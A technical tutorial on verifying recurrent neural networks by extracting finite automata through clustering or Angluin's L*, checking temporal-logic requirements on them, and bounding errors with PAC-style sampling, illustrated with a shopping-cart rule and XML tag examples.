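# Verifying and testing recurrent neural networks with extracted automata

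## Recurrent networks, finite automata and the checking problem

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks to analyze sentiment, predict time series, detect malware and intrusions, and control physical systems. Because the input can have any length, nobody can run the network on every possible input, and it is hard to predict from the trained weights what it will do on the rest. One line of research builds a finite automaton that imitates the network and studies the automaton instead, because it is far simpler and an algorithm can examine it completely. The imitation is nearly always approximate, so a recurring question is how much a finding about the automaton establishes about the network.

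### Two machines that read words

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as characters or the event types in a server log. A word is a finite sequence of these symbols, and λ is the empty word. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe a network R that accepts or rejects words as a pair of functions. The update function g takes the current hidden state h and the next symbol x and returns a new hidden state, h' = g(h, x). The classifier f maps a hidden state to "accept" or "reject". The network classifies a word by starting from a fixed initial state h₀, applying g once for each symbol in order, and applying f to the final state. The language of the network, L(R), is the set of words it accepts. The common architectures (Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs) differ in how they compute g, and the hidden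 state may have anywhere from a handful of dimensions to thousands.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, works the same way with a finite set of states in place of the vectors. It has a start state, a table giving the next state for each state and symbol, and a subset of accepting states. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its words. For example, the language (ab)* contains λ, ab, abab and so on. A DFA for it needs three states: one for words in the language, one for words that need a b next, and a dead state for words that cannot be extended to a word in the language.

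Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), treat a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states. This difference from finite automata determines which questions an algorithm can decide. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) restates the known result that an algorithm can tell in polynomial time whether two DFAs accept the same language. For recurrent networks, Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network accepts any word. His proof covers a simple class of networks whose update replaces negative values with zero and whose output function is a sigmoid. Such a network can simulate a probabilistic finite automaton, which moves between states at random, and the same question is undecidable for those automata.

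### The question to check

Suppose a DFA A accepts exactly the words that a requirement allows. The checking problem is to decide whether A accepts every word that the network R accepts, that is, whether L(R) ⊆ L(A). A word in L(R) but outside L(A) is a violation.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, ask for inclusion rather than equality because equality would require L(R) to be regular, which a trained network's language rarely is. Inclusion also lets the requirement capture only part of the task. Their example is a network that should recognise valid XML documents. No DFA can fully describe valid XML, because nesting can go arbitrarily deep, but a DFA can check that every opening tag from a fixed list has a matching closing tag somewhere later. This DFA accepts some invalid documents, but the network must reject every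 document that the DFA rejects. To look for words the network wrongly rejects, one inverts its outputs and checks inclusion in the complement of a DFA that describes words the network must accept.

Comparing two machines requires a stricter test, which is whether their languages are equal. Two languages L₁ and L₂ are equal exactly when their symmetric difference L₁ ⊕ L₂, the set of words that belong to exactly one of them, is empty. Checking a requirement involves only half of this set, the words in L(R) that are missing from L(A). Even this check is undecidable in general. If the requirement forbids every word, the network satisfies it exactly when L(R) is empty, and Bollig proves that emptiness is undecidable.

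High accuracy on a test set, the usual measure of a classifier, does not show that a network is correct either. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 characters. It classified all 40,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly, but it also accepted 25.net and 2hs.net, which have no @ sign. There are about three billion six-character words over that alphabet, so the test set could include almost none of them. The test words also came from the same generator as the training words, which made up addresses and altered some of them to get negative examples, so accuracy on the test set is little evidence of how the network classifies words the generator would not produce.

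Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the same gap in a classifier for logs from the Hadoop distributed file system. On 33,600 test logs, half of them abnormal, its accuracy was 98.35% and it never labelled an abnormal log as normal. Yet it labelled as normal some sequences containing symbols that had occurred only in abnormal logs. These sequences were artificial, so they prove that the classifier can make this mistake but don't show how often a real file system would produce such a log.

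Random testing can also miss faults that appear only in long words, even with a large test set. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate random words by stopping at each step with a fixed probability p, which gives a mean length of 1/p − 1. With p = 0.1, the mean is nine letters, and only about one word in 38,000 has a hundred letters or more.

### Reading an automaton off the hidden states

Methods for building the automaton either group the network's hidden states into regions or query the network without looking at its internals. Both kinds are still in use, as the related-work survey in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows.

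Grouping hidden states is simplest when they repeat exactly. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that track parity in a stream of symbols, and treats two words as leading to the same automaton state when the network gives them the same hidden vector. This merge is safe because the update function sends identical vectors to identical vectors for any given next symbol. Usually, though, vectors are only close together, and a method must decide which of them count as one state. The automaton is then an approximation, because two vectors in the same region can later diverge.

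*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. One runs the network on many words, records every hidden state, and clusters the recorded states. For each cluster and symbol, one then counts which cluster the network moves to next and keeps the most frequent destination. Finally, a standard minimisation algorithm merges equivalent states of the resulting automaton. Keeping only the most frequent destination discards the other transitions, and a rare error may be among them.

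The clustering step can produce too many states or too few. An early method cut each dimension into equal bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0), and a network with 50 hidden units has 2⁵⁰ possible regions. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on networks trained on ten-state languages, it could not complete an automaton in 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. The k-means algorithm limits the number of clusters by fixing it in advance at K, but a small K can merge states that behave differently. The same cluster then appears to lead to two different clusters on the same symbol, so the automaton looks random even though the network is deterministic.

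*Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) uses the smallest K for which the automaton and the network agree on more than 99% of validation words. This is a threshold on fidelity, the share of words drawn from a stated distribution on which the two give the same verdict. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues compute fidelity as the number of agreements divided by the number of words in a data set. They distinguish it from accuracy, which compares a machine's verdicts with the true labels.

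The distinction matters for verification. In the 2017 experiments, the extracted automata were sometimes more accurate than their source networks on long words. This is useful for building a better classifier but a problem for checking the network, because such an automaton disagrees with the network on words the network gets wrong and may satisfy a requirement that the network violates.

The same experiments give some reason for confidence, because Wang and colleagues found that the choice of initial hidden state made very little difference. A critic had argued in 1994 that extraction must be unstable, since nearby hidden states can drift apart exponentially fast. However, the experiments used the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over 0 and 1 that have long served as benchmarks (one is the set of words without 000). The correct automaton for each grammar is known and has at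 most six states, whereas for a network trained on real data there may be no correct automaton to recover.

### Learning an automaton from queries

The other family is based on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). L* learns an unknown language by making two kinds of query. In a membership query, it asks whether a given word belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes a DFA and asks whether the DFA accepts exactly the words in the language. If not, it receives a counterexample, a word on which the DFA and the language differ. Membership queries alone cannot identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers.

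L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a word and each column to a suffix, and the cell holds 1 if the word followed by the suffix is in the language and 0 otherwise. The upper rows are candidates for states, and the lower rows belong to the upper words extended by one symbol. L* treats two words with equal rows as the same state because no suffix tried so far separates them. Before L* can build a DFA, the table must be closed, meaning that every lower row equals some upper row, so that each transition has a destination. The table must also be consistent, meaning that if two upper words have equal rows, adding the same symbol to both gives words whose rows are also equal.

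Mayr and colleagues show a run of L* on the language (ab)*. The table starts with the upper word λ, the lower words a and b, and the single suffix λ. The row of λ is 1 and the row of a is 0, so the table is not closed. L* therefore moves a to the upper part and adds aa and ab to the lower part. The table is now closed and consistent, with two different rows. The resulting two-state DFA treats a and b alike as first letters, so it accepts bb, which is not in (ab)*. An equivalence query then returns bb as a counterexample.

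L* then adds b and bb to the upper rows. With only the suffix λ, a and b have the same row, yet ab is in the language and bb is not. The table is inconsistent, and the cure is a new column for the suffix b:

| Word | Part of table | Suffix λ | Suffix b | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | 1 | 0 | complete |
| a | upper | 0 | 1 | b must follow |
| b | upper | 0 | 0 | dead |
| bb | upper | 0 | 0 | dead |
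| aa | lower | 0 | 0 | dead |
| ab | lower | 1 | 0 | complete |
| ba | lower | 0 | 0 | dead |
| bba | lower | 0 | 0 | dead |
| bbb | lower | 0 | 0 | dead |

Three distinct rows give the three states of the correct DFA, and the second equivalence query succeeds. The whole run needs verdicts on fourteen different words.

If the language is regular and all answers are correct, L* always ends with the smallest DFA for it. Words with different rows must lead to different states in any DFA for the language, so if the smallest DFA has m states, the table can hold at most m distinct rows. Every counterexample forces at least one new distinct row, so L* makes at most m equivalence queries. For a version that finds the informative suffix by binary search, the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a bound of m log n + m²(1 + s) membership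 queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample and s is the size of the alphabet.

### Why the guarantee lapses for networks

To apply L* to a network, one uses the network to answer the algorithm's queries. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the word and reading its classification. However, the guarantee does not hold, because neither of its conditions is met.

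L(R) may not be regular, in which case L* may never stop. Weiss and colleagues saw this with networks trained on balanced parentheses, a language that no DFA recognizes. Each proposed automaton handled brackets up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised the depth by one. A network on a real computer has finite precision and hence finitely many states, but 50 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers allow up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ of them, far too many for an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of states. Practical versions therefore cap the size of the automaton, the length of the queries or the running time.

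Second, nobody can answer the equivalence queries exactly. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a closely related problem is undecidable. In that problem, a probabilistic or weighted automaton is compared with a recurrent language model, which assigns weights to words instead of accepting or rejecting them. Angluin had already proposed testing the proposed automaton on random words instead, and accepting it if it agrees with the target on all of them. If the sample is large enough, an accepted automaton will probably disagree with the target only rarely on words from the same distribution. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposed automaton with a second one built from the network's hidden states, and point out that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee agreement with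 the network.

We can still determine exactly whether the network accepts any single word, and the main uses of an extracted automaton rely on this to different degrees. The most direct use is to check a requirement on the automaton, where inclusion is easy to decide, and then run any violating word through the network to see whether the violation is real. Disagreements between the automaton and the network, or between two automata, also lead to inputs that the network misclassifies, even without a written requirement. Testers can also use the automaton's states and transitions as a map of the network's behaviour, record which of them a test set has visited, and choose new words to reach the rest.

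## Checking a requirement on an extracted automaton

The simplest procedure is to finish extracting an automaton and then check the requirement on it. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) describes using any extraction method to build a DFA H whose language is close to L(R), then deciding whether L(H) ⊆ L(A), where A is the DFA for the requirement. Because H and A are both finite, an algorithm can decide this exactly. If the inclusion fails, the algorithm returns a counterexample, a word that H accepts and A rejects. Running this word through the network shows whether the network accepts it too.

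### Writing the requirement as a formula

Suppose a network reads the log of a customer's session in an online shop and accepts the sessions it classifies as valid. The symbols are a (add a product to the cart), e (empty the cart) and b (buy, which also leaves the cart empty). One can draw a DFA for a rule about such words by hand, but it is often easier to write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, and have a program translate it into a DFA.

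Pnueli's logic describes infinite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the version for finite words, LTLf. A formula holds or fails at each position of a word, and a word satisfies the formula if it holds at the first position. The formula a holds wherever the symbol is a. Larger formulas use ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and these temporal operators:

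- X φ ("next") holds if there is a next position and φ holds there.
- N φ ("weak next") holds if φ holds at the next position or there is no next position.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds from now to the end of the word.
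- φ R ψ ("release") holds if ψ holds up to and including the first position where φ holds, or to the end if φ never holds.

*DeepDFA* (2026) defines the other temporal operators from X and U, for example N φ as ¬X¬φ and φ R ψ as ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). X and N differ only at the end of a word. The word ba violates G(a → X b), because nothing follows the a, but it satisfies G(a → N b).

Three common kinds of requirement look like this for the shop:

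| Requirement | Formula | States in the smallest DFA | A word that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer never empties the cart | G ¬e | 2 | ae |
| The customer buys only after adding something | a R ¬b | 3 | eb |
| The customer eventually buys after every addition | G(a → F b) | 2 | aba |

No continuation can repair a word that breaks either of the first two rules, so the DFAs for those rules have a dead state. A word that breaks the third rule can sometimes be repaired by adding letters. For example, aba breaks the rule but abab satisfies it.

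The formula a R ¬b constrains only the first purchase, since after one a the customer may buy any number of times. To forbid every purchase from an empty cart, the formula must also cover what happens after e and after b. With only three symbols, the cart contains something exactly when the last symbol was a. The rule is therefore ¬b ∧ G((e ∨ b) → N ¬b), which means that no word starts with b and no b directly follows an e or another b. If the alphabet also had a symbol for browsing, which leaves the cart unchanged, this rule would miss an illegal purchase made after browsing. Both occurrences of ¬b would then have to become a R ¬b.

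### Translating the formula into a DFA

For every LTLf formula there is a DFA that accepts exactly the words satisfying it. Each state records what the rest of the word must still satisfy. For G(a → F b), the DFA starts with no obligations. Reading a creates the obligation F b, reading b removes it, and reading e changes nothing. The DFA accepts if no obligation remains when the word ends. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) uses the same constraint for logs of business processes, where each position also carries a single activity. In general LTLf, several propositions can be true at one position, so the automaton's alphabet consists of all sets of propositions, and its size grows exponentially with the number of propositions.

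De Giacomo and Vardi translate the formula through an alternating automaton, which can track several obligations at once. It has roughly one state per subformula, so its size grows linearly with the formula. A nondeterministic automaton needs a state for each set of obligations, so it can be exponentially larger, and converting it into a DFA can add another exponential. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) therefore gives a doubly exponential bound on the size of the DFA. Many practical requirements need much smaller automata than this worst case. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) checks network protocols and embedded controllers, using a tool called Spot to translate LTL formulas. It gives as a typical specification a two-state automaton in which a response may only follow a request.

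*Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that logic with only past operators can express the same properties as LTLf, yet its worst-case DFA size is exponentially smaller. A DFA can track whether each past subformula is true at the current position and update these values with every symbol, so n subformulas need at most about 2ⁿ states. The cart rule is natural to write in this form, as "whenever the symbol is b, the previous symbol was a". This approach helps only if one writes the rule with past operators from the start, because converting an existing LTLf formula takes a lot of computation.

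LTLf can express fewer properties than DFAs can. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that it cannot express the property that a word has even length, which a two-state DFA can check. LTLf formulas are also evaluated only on non-empty words, so whoever builds A must decide separately whether to allow the empty word. The check itself still works on any DFA, whether it comes from a formula, a regular expression or a drawing.

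### Forbidding words and demanding acceptance

The cart rule forbids certain words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the term "negative specification" for a DFA N that accepts the words the network must reject, and in that case A is the complement of N. One example is their rule that every opening XML tag needs a later closing tag, which has the form G(open → F close) for each tag. The document `<book><author></author><author></book>` breaks this rule because no closing author tag follows the second opening one. The document `<book><author><author></author></book>` satisfies it, although it is not valid XML, because the single closing author tag comes after both opening ones.

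A DFA for the whole rule must track, for every tag, whether a closing tag is still due, which takes 2ᵏ states for k tags. Checking one tag at a time avoids this. A network satisfies the whole rule exactly when it satisfies the rule for each tag, and a DFA for one tag needs only two states.

A positive specification is a DFA P for words that the network must accept, so the requirement is L(P) ⊆ L(R). For XML, P could describe the valid documents whose tags are nested at most three deep, which form a regular language. To check the requirement on the extracted automaton H, we search for a word that P accepts and H rejects. No DFA describes the network's whole task, but using both specifications requires it to accept all the shallow valid documents and reject all documents with an unclosed tag. Documents that neither specification covers remain unchecked.

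### Requirements on infinite runs

A controller or a server monitor may run with no planned end, and a formula's meaning can change when there is no last position. On an infinite run, G F b requires infinitely many purchases, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite word, G F b and F G b both hold exactly when the last symbol is b. Copying a formula written for infinite runs into a check on finite words is therefore unsafe.

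A Büchi automaton reads infinite words. In Bollig's definition, it accepts a word if some run on that word visits an accepting state infinitely often. Finding an accepted word requires finding a reachable accepting state that lies on a cycle, which takes linear time. The resulting counterexample is a finite word u followed by endless repetitions of a finite word v, so a network cannot finish reading it.

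In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) encode such a run as the finite word u$v and train networks to classify these encodings. They trained on encodings of at most 64 symbols and tested on lengths up to 512. For 25 of 27 tasks, accuracy on the longer words was above 98%. For the other two, accuracy was perfect on the training lengths but fell to 50% once the encodings passed about 300 symbols. Replay is thus possible for networks trained on this encoding, but not for a classifier of finished sessions, which cannot classify an infinite one.

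Another approach reduces questions about infinite runs to questions about their finite prefixes. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends finite-word formulas by stating whether they must hold for all prefixes, at least one, infinitely many, or all but finitely many. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows how to translate LTL formulas in a certain normal form into this logic in linear time, so most of the work can again use DFAs. Rules such as the cart rule do not need this, because a finite prefix is enough to break them.

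### The check, worked through on the shopping cart

The inclusion L(H) ⊆ L(A) holds exactly when no word is accepted by H and rejected by A. To find out, one complements A, combines the complement with H in a product automaton, and searches the product for a reachable accepting state. Suppose that extraction from the shop network has produced an H with two accepting states, q0 and q1, and a rejecting sink. The DFA A for the cart rule has the accepting states "empty" and "full" and a rejecting dead state. Both machines start in the first state listed:

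| Machine | State | On a | On e | On b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | q0 | q1 | q0 | sink |
| H | q1 | q1 | q1 | q0 |
| H | sink | sink | sink | sink |
| A | empty | full | empty | dead |
| A | full | full | empty | empty |
| A | dead | dead | dead | dead |

Complementing A swaps its accepting and rejecting states, so "dead" becomes the only accepting state. Pellen and colleagues state in their definitions that A must have a transition for every state and symbol before the swap. If A had been drawn without the dead state and without a transition for b from "empty", no state would accept after the swap, so the product would accept nothing and every network would pass the check.

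A state of the product is a pair with one state from H and one from A, and both parts move on each symbol. A pair is accepting if H accepts and A is dead. Starting from (q0, empty), a breadth-first search finds these pairs:

| Pair | First reached by | On a | On e | On b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (q0, empty) | λ | (q1, full) | (q0, empty) | (sink, dead) |
| (q1, full) | a | (q1, full) | (q1, empty) | (q0, empty) |
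| (sink, dead) | b | (sink, dead) | (sink, dead) | (sink, dead) |
| (q1, empty) | ae | (q1, full) | (q1, empty) | (q0, dead) |

The word b breaks the rule, but it is not a counterexample because H rejects it. The search first reaches an accepting pair, (q0, dead), through a, e and b. H accepts aeb, a session in which the customer adds a product, empties the cart and buys. Because the search goes through shorter words first, aeb is a shortest counterexample.

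The table shows that the error occurs after ae, when the cart is empty but H is still in q1, the state in which it permits a purchase. The pair (q1, empty) also has a loop on e, so aeeb, aeeeb and all longer words of this form are counterexamples too.

The product has at most the number of states in H times the number in A, which is nine here, and searching it takes time linear in its size. If the requirement is already given as an automaton that accepts the forbidden words, no complement is needed. Pellen and colleagues have such specifications, which they call "bug automata", for two security protocols.

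### Replay and spurious counterexamples

The product proves that H violates the requirement. To check whether the network does too, one runs it on aeb. If the network accepts the word, it violates the requirement, regardless of how H was built or how closely H matches the network. If the network rejects the word, the counterexample is spurious, and H is wrong about at least this word.

Extraction by clustering can easily produce such an error. Suppose the hidden vectors that follow a and ae are close enough to fall into the same cluster. If the recorded words contain ab much more often than aeb, the most frequent destination from this cluster on b is an accepting cluster. H then accepts aeb even if the network rejects it.

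With the original version of L*, this H could arise only from a network that violates the rule. To tell q0 from q1, L* needs a column for the suffix b. It then gives q1 an e-transition back to itself only if the network has accepted some word ending in eb, and every such word breaks the rule. In other automata, however, a counterexample can combine transitions that L* has tested only on other words, so it can still be spurious.

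The verdict on H and the truth about the network can combine in four ways:

| | Network satisfies the requirement | Network violates the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| H satisfies the requirement | The verdict is right | The check misses the violation, and there is no word to replay |
| H violates the requirement | Every counterexample is spurious | Replay confirms a violation if the chosen word is a real one |

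The top row is harder to interpret because we can't tell from the result which of its two cases holds. If we correct H so that e leads from q1 to q0, H follows the cart rule exactly and passes the check, but the network might still accept an a followed by fifty e's and a b. The likelihood of such a miss depends on how closely H matches the network, which random testing can bound.

The network may violate the requirement even if a replay fails. For example, it might reject aeb, which makes that counterexample spurious, but accept aeeb, which breaks the rule. Replaying several words from the loop is therefore worthwhile. A confirmed violation is conclusive, but no number of failed replays proves that the network satisfies the requirement.

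A pass would be conclusive too if H accepted every word that the network accepts. Then L(R) ⊆ L(H) and L(H) ⊆ L(A) give L(R) ⊆ L(A), and, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues note, H may accept any number of extra words. More extra words lead to more spurious counterexamples. For a positive specification, H must instead accept only words that the network accepts. Neither clustering nor L* guarantees either relation for a recurrent network.

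Some abstraction methods do guarantee that H accepts everything the original system accepts. With these methods, the standard remedy for spurious counterexamples is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which uses each one to make the abstraction finer. L* can similarly use the spurious word as the counterexample to an equivalence query. For this reason, Khmelnitsky and colleagues check the requirement during learning, which also avoids the often long wait for a complete automaton.

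### Deriving formulas from a network

Checking determines whether a network obeys a given formula. In *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, Ghosh and Neider (2020) instead present LEXR, a program that searches for an LTLf formula describing what a network R accepts. A formula covering all words could be very long, so the user supplies a query formula ψ that selects the words of interest. LEXR then looks for a formula φ with L(φ) = L(R) ∩ L(ψ). For example, if R accepts the non-empty words made only of a's or only of b's and the query is F a, the correct formula is G a.

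LEXR alternates between proposing a formula and testing it. The learner collects words with their correct verdicts and uses a solver for propositional logic to find a formula that fits them all with as few distinct subformulas as possible. The verifier then compares the formula with the network on random words. For the i-th proposal, it draws (i ln 2 − ln δ)/ε words, rounded up. With ε = δ = 0.05, that is 74 words for the first proposal and 199 for the tenth. If the verifier finds a disagreement, the learner adds that word to its collection and tries again. Otherwise, LEXR returns the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned formula disagrees with the network on less than a fraction ε of words from the same distribution.

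Ghosh and Neider compared LEXR with a method by Mayr and Yovine that learns DFAs from queries and random tests. They repeated each experiment 250 times with a 400-second limit. On a network trained to accept words containing an a, with the query F b, LEXR took 13.5 seconds on average to return (F a) ∧ (F b), which agreed with the network on every test word. The other method took 218 seconds and produced DFAs with 27 states on average and 98.5% agreement. On a network for balanced parentheses, LEXR reached full agreement for nine of twelve queries, with formulas of size at most eight. It ran out of time on the other three, and its last formulas agreed with the network on only 54% of test words.

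LEXR also failed on one simple task, where the network was trained to accept words containing ab, the query was F c, and the expected formula had size eight. It timed out with formulas that reached 57% agreement on average, compared with 99% for DFAs with about 44 states. Finding a smallest formula takes a lot of computation when formulas are large. Some networks also have no accurate LTLf description, in which case LEXR may never stop by itself.

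The most useful result for verification came from a network that should accept a word only if b immediately follows every a, written G(a → X b). Although the network classified the whole test set correctly, LEXR returned a different formula, G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)). This formula allows any number of c's between an a and the b that must follow it. The verifier had found a 34-symbol word that the network accepted, in which a c follows the sixth symbol, an a. This word violates the intended rule whether or not the formula correctly describes the rest of the network's behaviour.

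A user can also choose a query that describes the forbidden words. If the network accepts none of them, the right answer is the formula "false". But LEXR may also return "false" for a network that accepts some of them, because that formula is accurate enough whenever the accepted forbidden words have a total probability below ε.

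## What a statistical match guarantees about the network

LEXR's parameters ε and δ belong to a general method for testing a guess about a black box, and the guess can also be an extracted automaton. The method uses a probability distribution D over words. The disagreement between the network R and the automaton H is the probability that exactly one of them accepts a random word from D, meaning that the word belongs to L(R) ⊕ L(H). Fidelity under D is one minus this probability. Angluin credits Valiant with introducing, in 1984, a probabilistic criterion of success for learners in place of an exactly correct answer. H is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with confidence at least 1 − δ, its disagreement with R is at most ε.

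### From an agreeing sample to a bound on disagreement

Take a finished automaton H, draw m new words independently from D, and run both machines on each. Suppose they give the same verdict every time. If the true disagreement is d, one word shows no difference with probability 1 − d, and m words in a row show none with probability (1 − d)ᵐ. For any d above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm) because 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x). A bad automaton therefore passes with probability below δ as soon as

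m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 4,605.2, so 4,606 words are enough. Without the exponential approximation, the bound is ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε), which gives 4,603 words. *Monte Carlo Model Checking* uses this exact formula to search finite-state systems for runs that violate an LTL formula. Halving ε doubles the sample, but dividing δ by ten adds only about 2,300 words. The sample size does not depend on the size of the alphabet, the number of hidden units or the number of states in H.

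The confidence level describes the test, not the particular automaton. If the disagreement is above 0.001, the chance of finding no differences in a sample of 4,606 words is less than 1%. The probability that H is good also depends on how often the extraction method produces bad automata, so it need not be 99%. A larger sample can't remove the doubt completely. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die that shows the same face a million times in a row, which a fair die could also do, with a minute probability.

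The test words must also be ones that were not used to build or choose H. An automaton built by clustering usually fits the words that supplied the clusters, and L* corrects its automaton on each counterexample it receives, so agreement on those words is no evidence that H matches the network on others. A validation set used to choose the number of clusters has the same problem, because the automaton was chosen partly for fitting that set.

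### Carrying the bound over to a requirement

Let w be a word with which R violates the requirement A. If H accepts w too, then w is a violation by H. If H rejects w, the two machines disagree on it. Every violation by the network falls under one of these cases, so

P(R violates A) ≤ P(H violates A) + P(R and H disagree).

When the inclusion check on H succeeds, the first term on the right is zero, so the network violates the requirement with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If the check fails, the spurious counterexamples, which are the words that H accepts, A forbids and R rejects, have a total probability of at most ε, with the same confidence. Mayr and colleagues prove both bounds in a proposition about post-learning verification, their name for checking a requirement on an automaton after extracting it.

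According to Mayr and colleagues, whether H passes or fails the check, the probability that this verdict does not hold for the network is at most ε. When the check fails, the model checker finds its counterexample by searching a graph, not by sampling from D, so ε is not the probability that this particular word is spurious. If H's violating words have a total probability below ε, all of them may be spurious.

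It therefore helps to know how probable H's violations are. Exchanging R and H in the inequality gives P(R violates A) ≥ P(H violates A) − ε, and P(H violates A) can be computed exactly because H and A are finite. For example, let H be the faulty automaton for the online shop, which permits a purchase after "add, empty the cart". Suppose random words stop with probability 0.1 before each symbol and otherwise continue with a, e or b, each equally likely. Solving a small system of linear equations over the product automaton gives a probability of 0.046 that H violates the cart rule. If H has passed the agreement test with ε = 0.001, the network violates the rule with probability at least 0.045, and at most about 2% of H's violating words, weighted by probability, are spurious.

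The counterexample aeb has probability 0.3³ × 0.1 = 0.0027. This is more than ε, so the network and the automaton must agree on it if the bound holds. The next word from the loop, aeeb, has probability 0.00081, which is below ε, so it could be spurious. Replaying a counterexample on the network is still the better check, because a single run shows for certain whether it is real, while the bound holds only with 99% confidence.

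*Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) reports the opposite outcome for a network trained on action sequences from a model of a cruise controller. The network reached 99.91% accuracy. The requirement was that the driver may brake only after accelerating, with no other braking in between. Seven extractions finished within the 200-second time limit, and five of the resulting automata violated the requirement, but the network rejected every counterexample the model checker returned. The researchers then generated two million random words for each of the five automata and found none that both violated the requirement on the automaton and was accepted by the network.

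For two million words without a hit, the formula above gives an upper bound of 2.3 in a million on the probability of a hit, at 99% confidence. This bound does not cover violations on words that the automaton rejects. All the extracted automata had also exceeded the limit on their number of states, so the researchers could not assume that the ε they had asked for was met.

### Estimating a probability takes far more words

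Statistical model checking usually estimates a probability, which is more ambitious than a yes-or-no test. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as running many random simulations of a system and computing an interval that contains the unknown probability with a stated confidence. Because the method stores no map of the system's states, it also works on systems too large to explore.

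Khmelnitsky and colleagues apply the idea to networks with a procedure that draws random words and stops at the first one that R accepts and A rejects. If it finds none in ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) words, it reports that the requirement holds up to an error of ε. This sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average can differ from the true one. Their experiments used ε = δ = 0.0005, which gives a sample of about 16.6 million words, whereas (1/ε) ln(1/δ) is about 15,200. Each run lasted at most ten minutes and tested 286,000 words on average, so at most two of the 138 runs can have tested the full sample.

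| ε | δ | Words needed if none may fail | Words needed by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 300 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 4,606 | 2,649,159 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 15,202 | 16,588,100 |

Both formulas are correct, but they solve different problems. Hoeffding's inequality yields an estimate within ε of the true probability, whatever that probability is, including values near one half, which are the hardest to estimate. The random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so telling a rate of 0.5000 from one of 0.5005 takes millions of words. Ruling out a rate above 0.0005 after seeing no failures takes far fewer. The smaller sample is therefore enough to support Khmelnitsky and colleagues' conclusion that a sample without violations bounds the violation rate by ε.

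Even for estimation, Budde and colleagues advise against the Hoeffding sample size and recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. At ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 samples instead of Hoeffding's 18,445. After m words with no violation, its upper end is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/m), or roughly ln(2/δ)/m, which is close to the zero-failure bound.

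The textbook confidence interval, which approximates the binomial by a normal distribution, is dangerous here because with no observed violations its estimated spread is zero. It then shrinks to the single point 0, which would mean the network never fails. Budde and colleagues class the interval as unsound because, for some true probabilities, it misses the true value more often than its confidence level allows.

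### Repeated tests and remaining disagreements

L* usually needs several equivalence tests, and each one is another chance for a bad automaton to pass. If δ = 0.01 for every test and L* proposes a hundred bad automata, the probability that at least one passes can reach 63%.

The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error unequally. The first test gets δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on, and these shares never add up to more than δ. If i tests have gone before, the next one may err with probability δ/2^(i+1), and substituting this into the sample formula gives the size that LEXR also uses:

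m ≥ (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first test needs 5,299 words and each later test needs about 693 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 11,537. Every test needs a fresh sample because L* has already adjusted the automaton to a counterexample from the previous sample.

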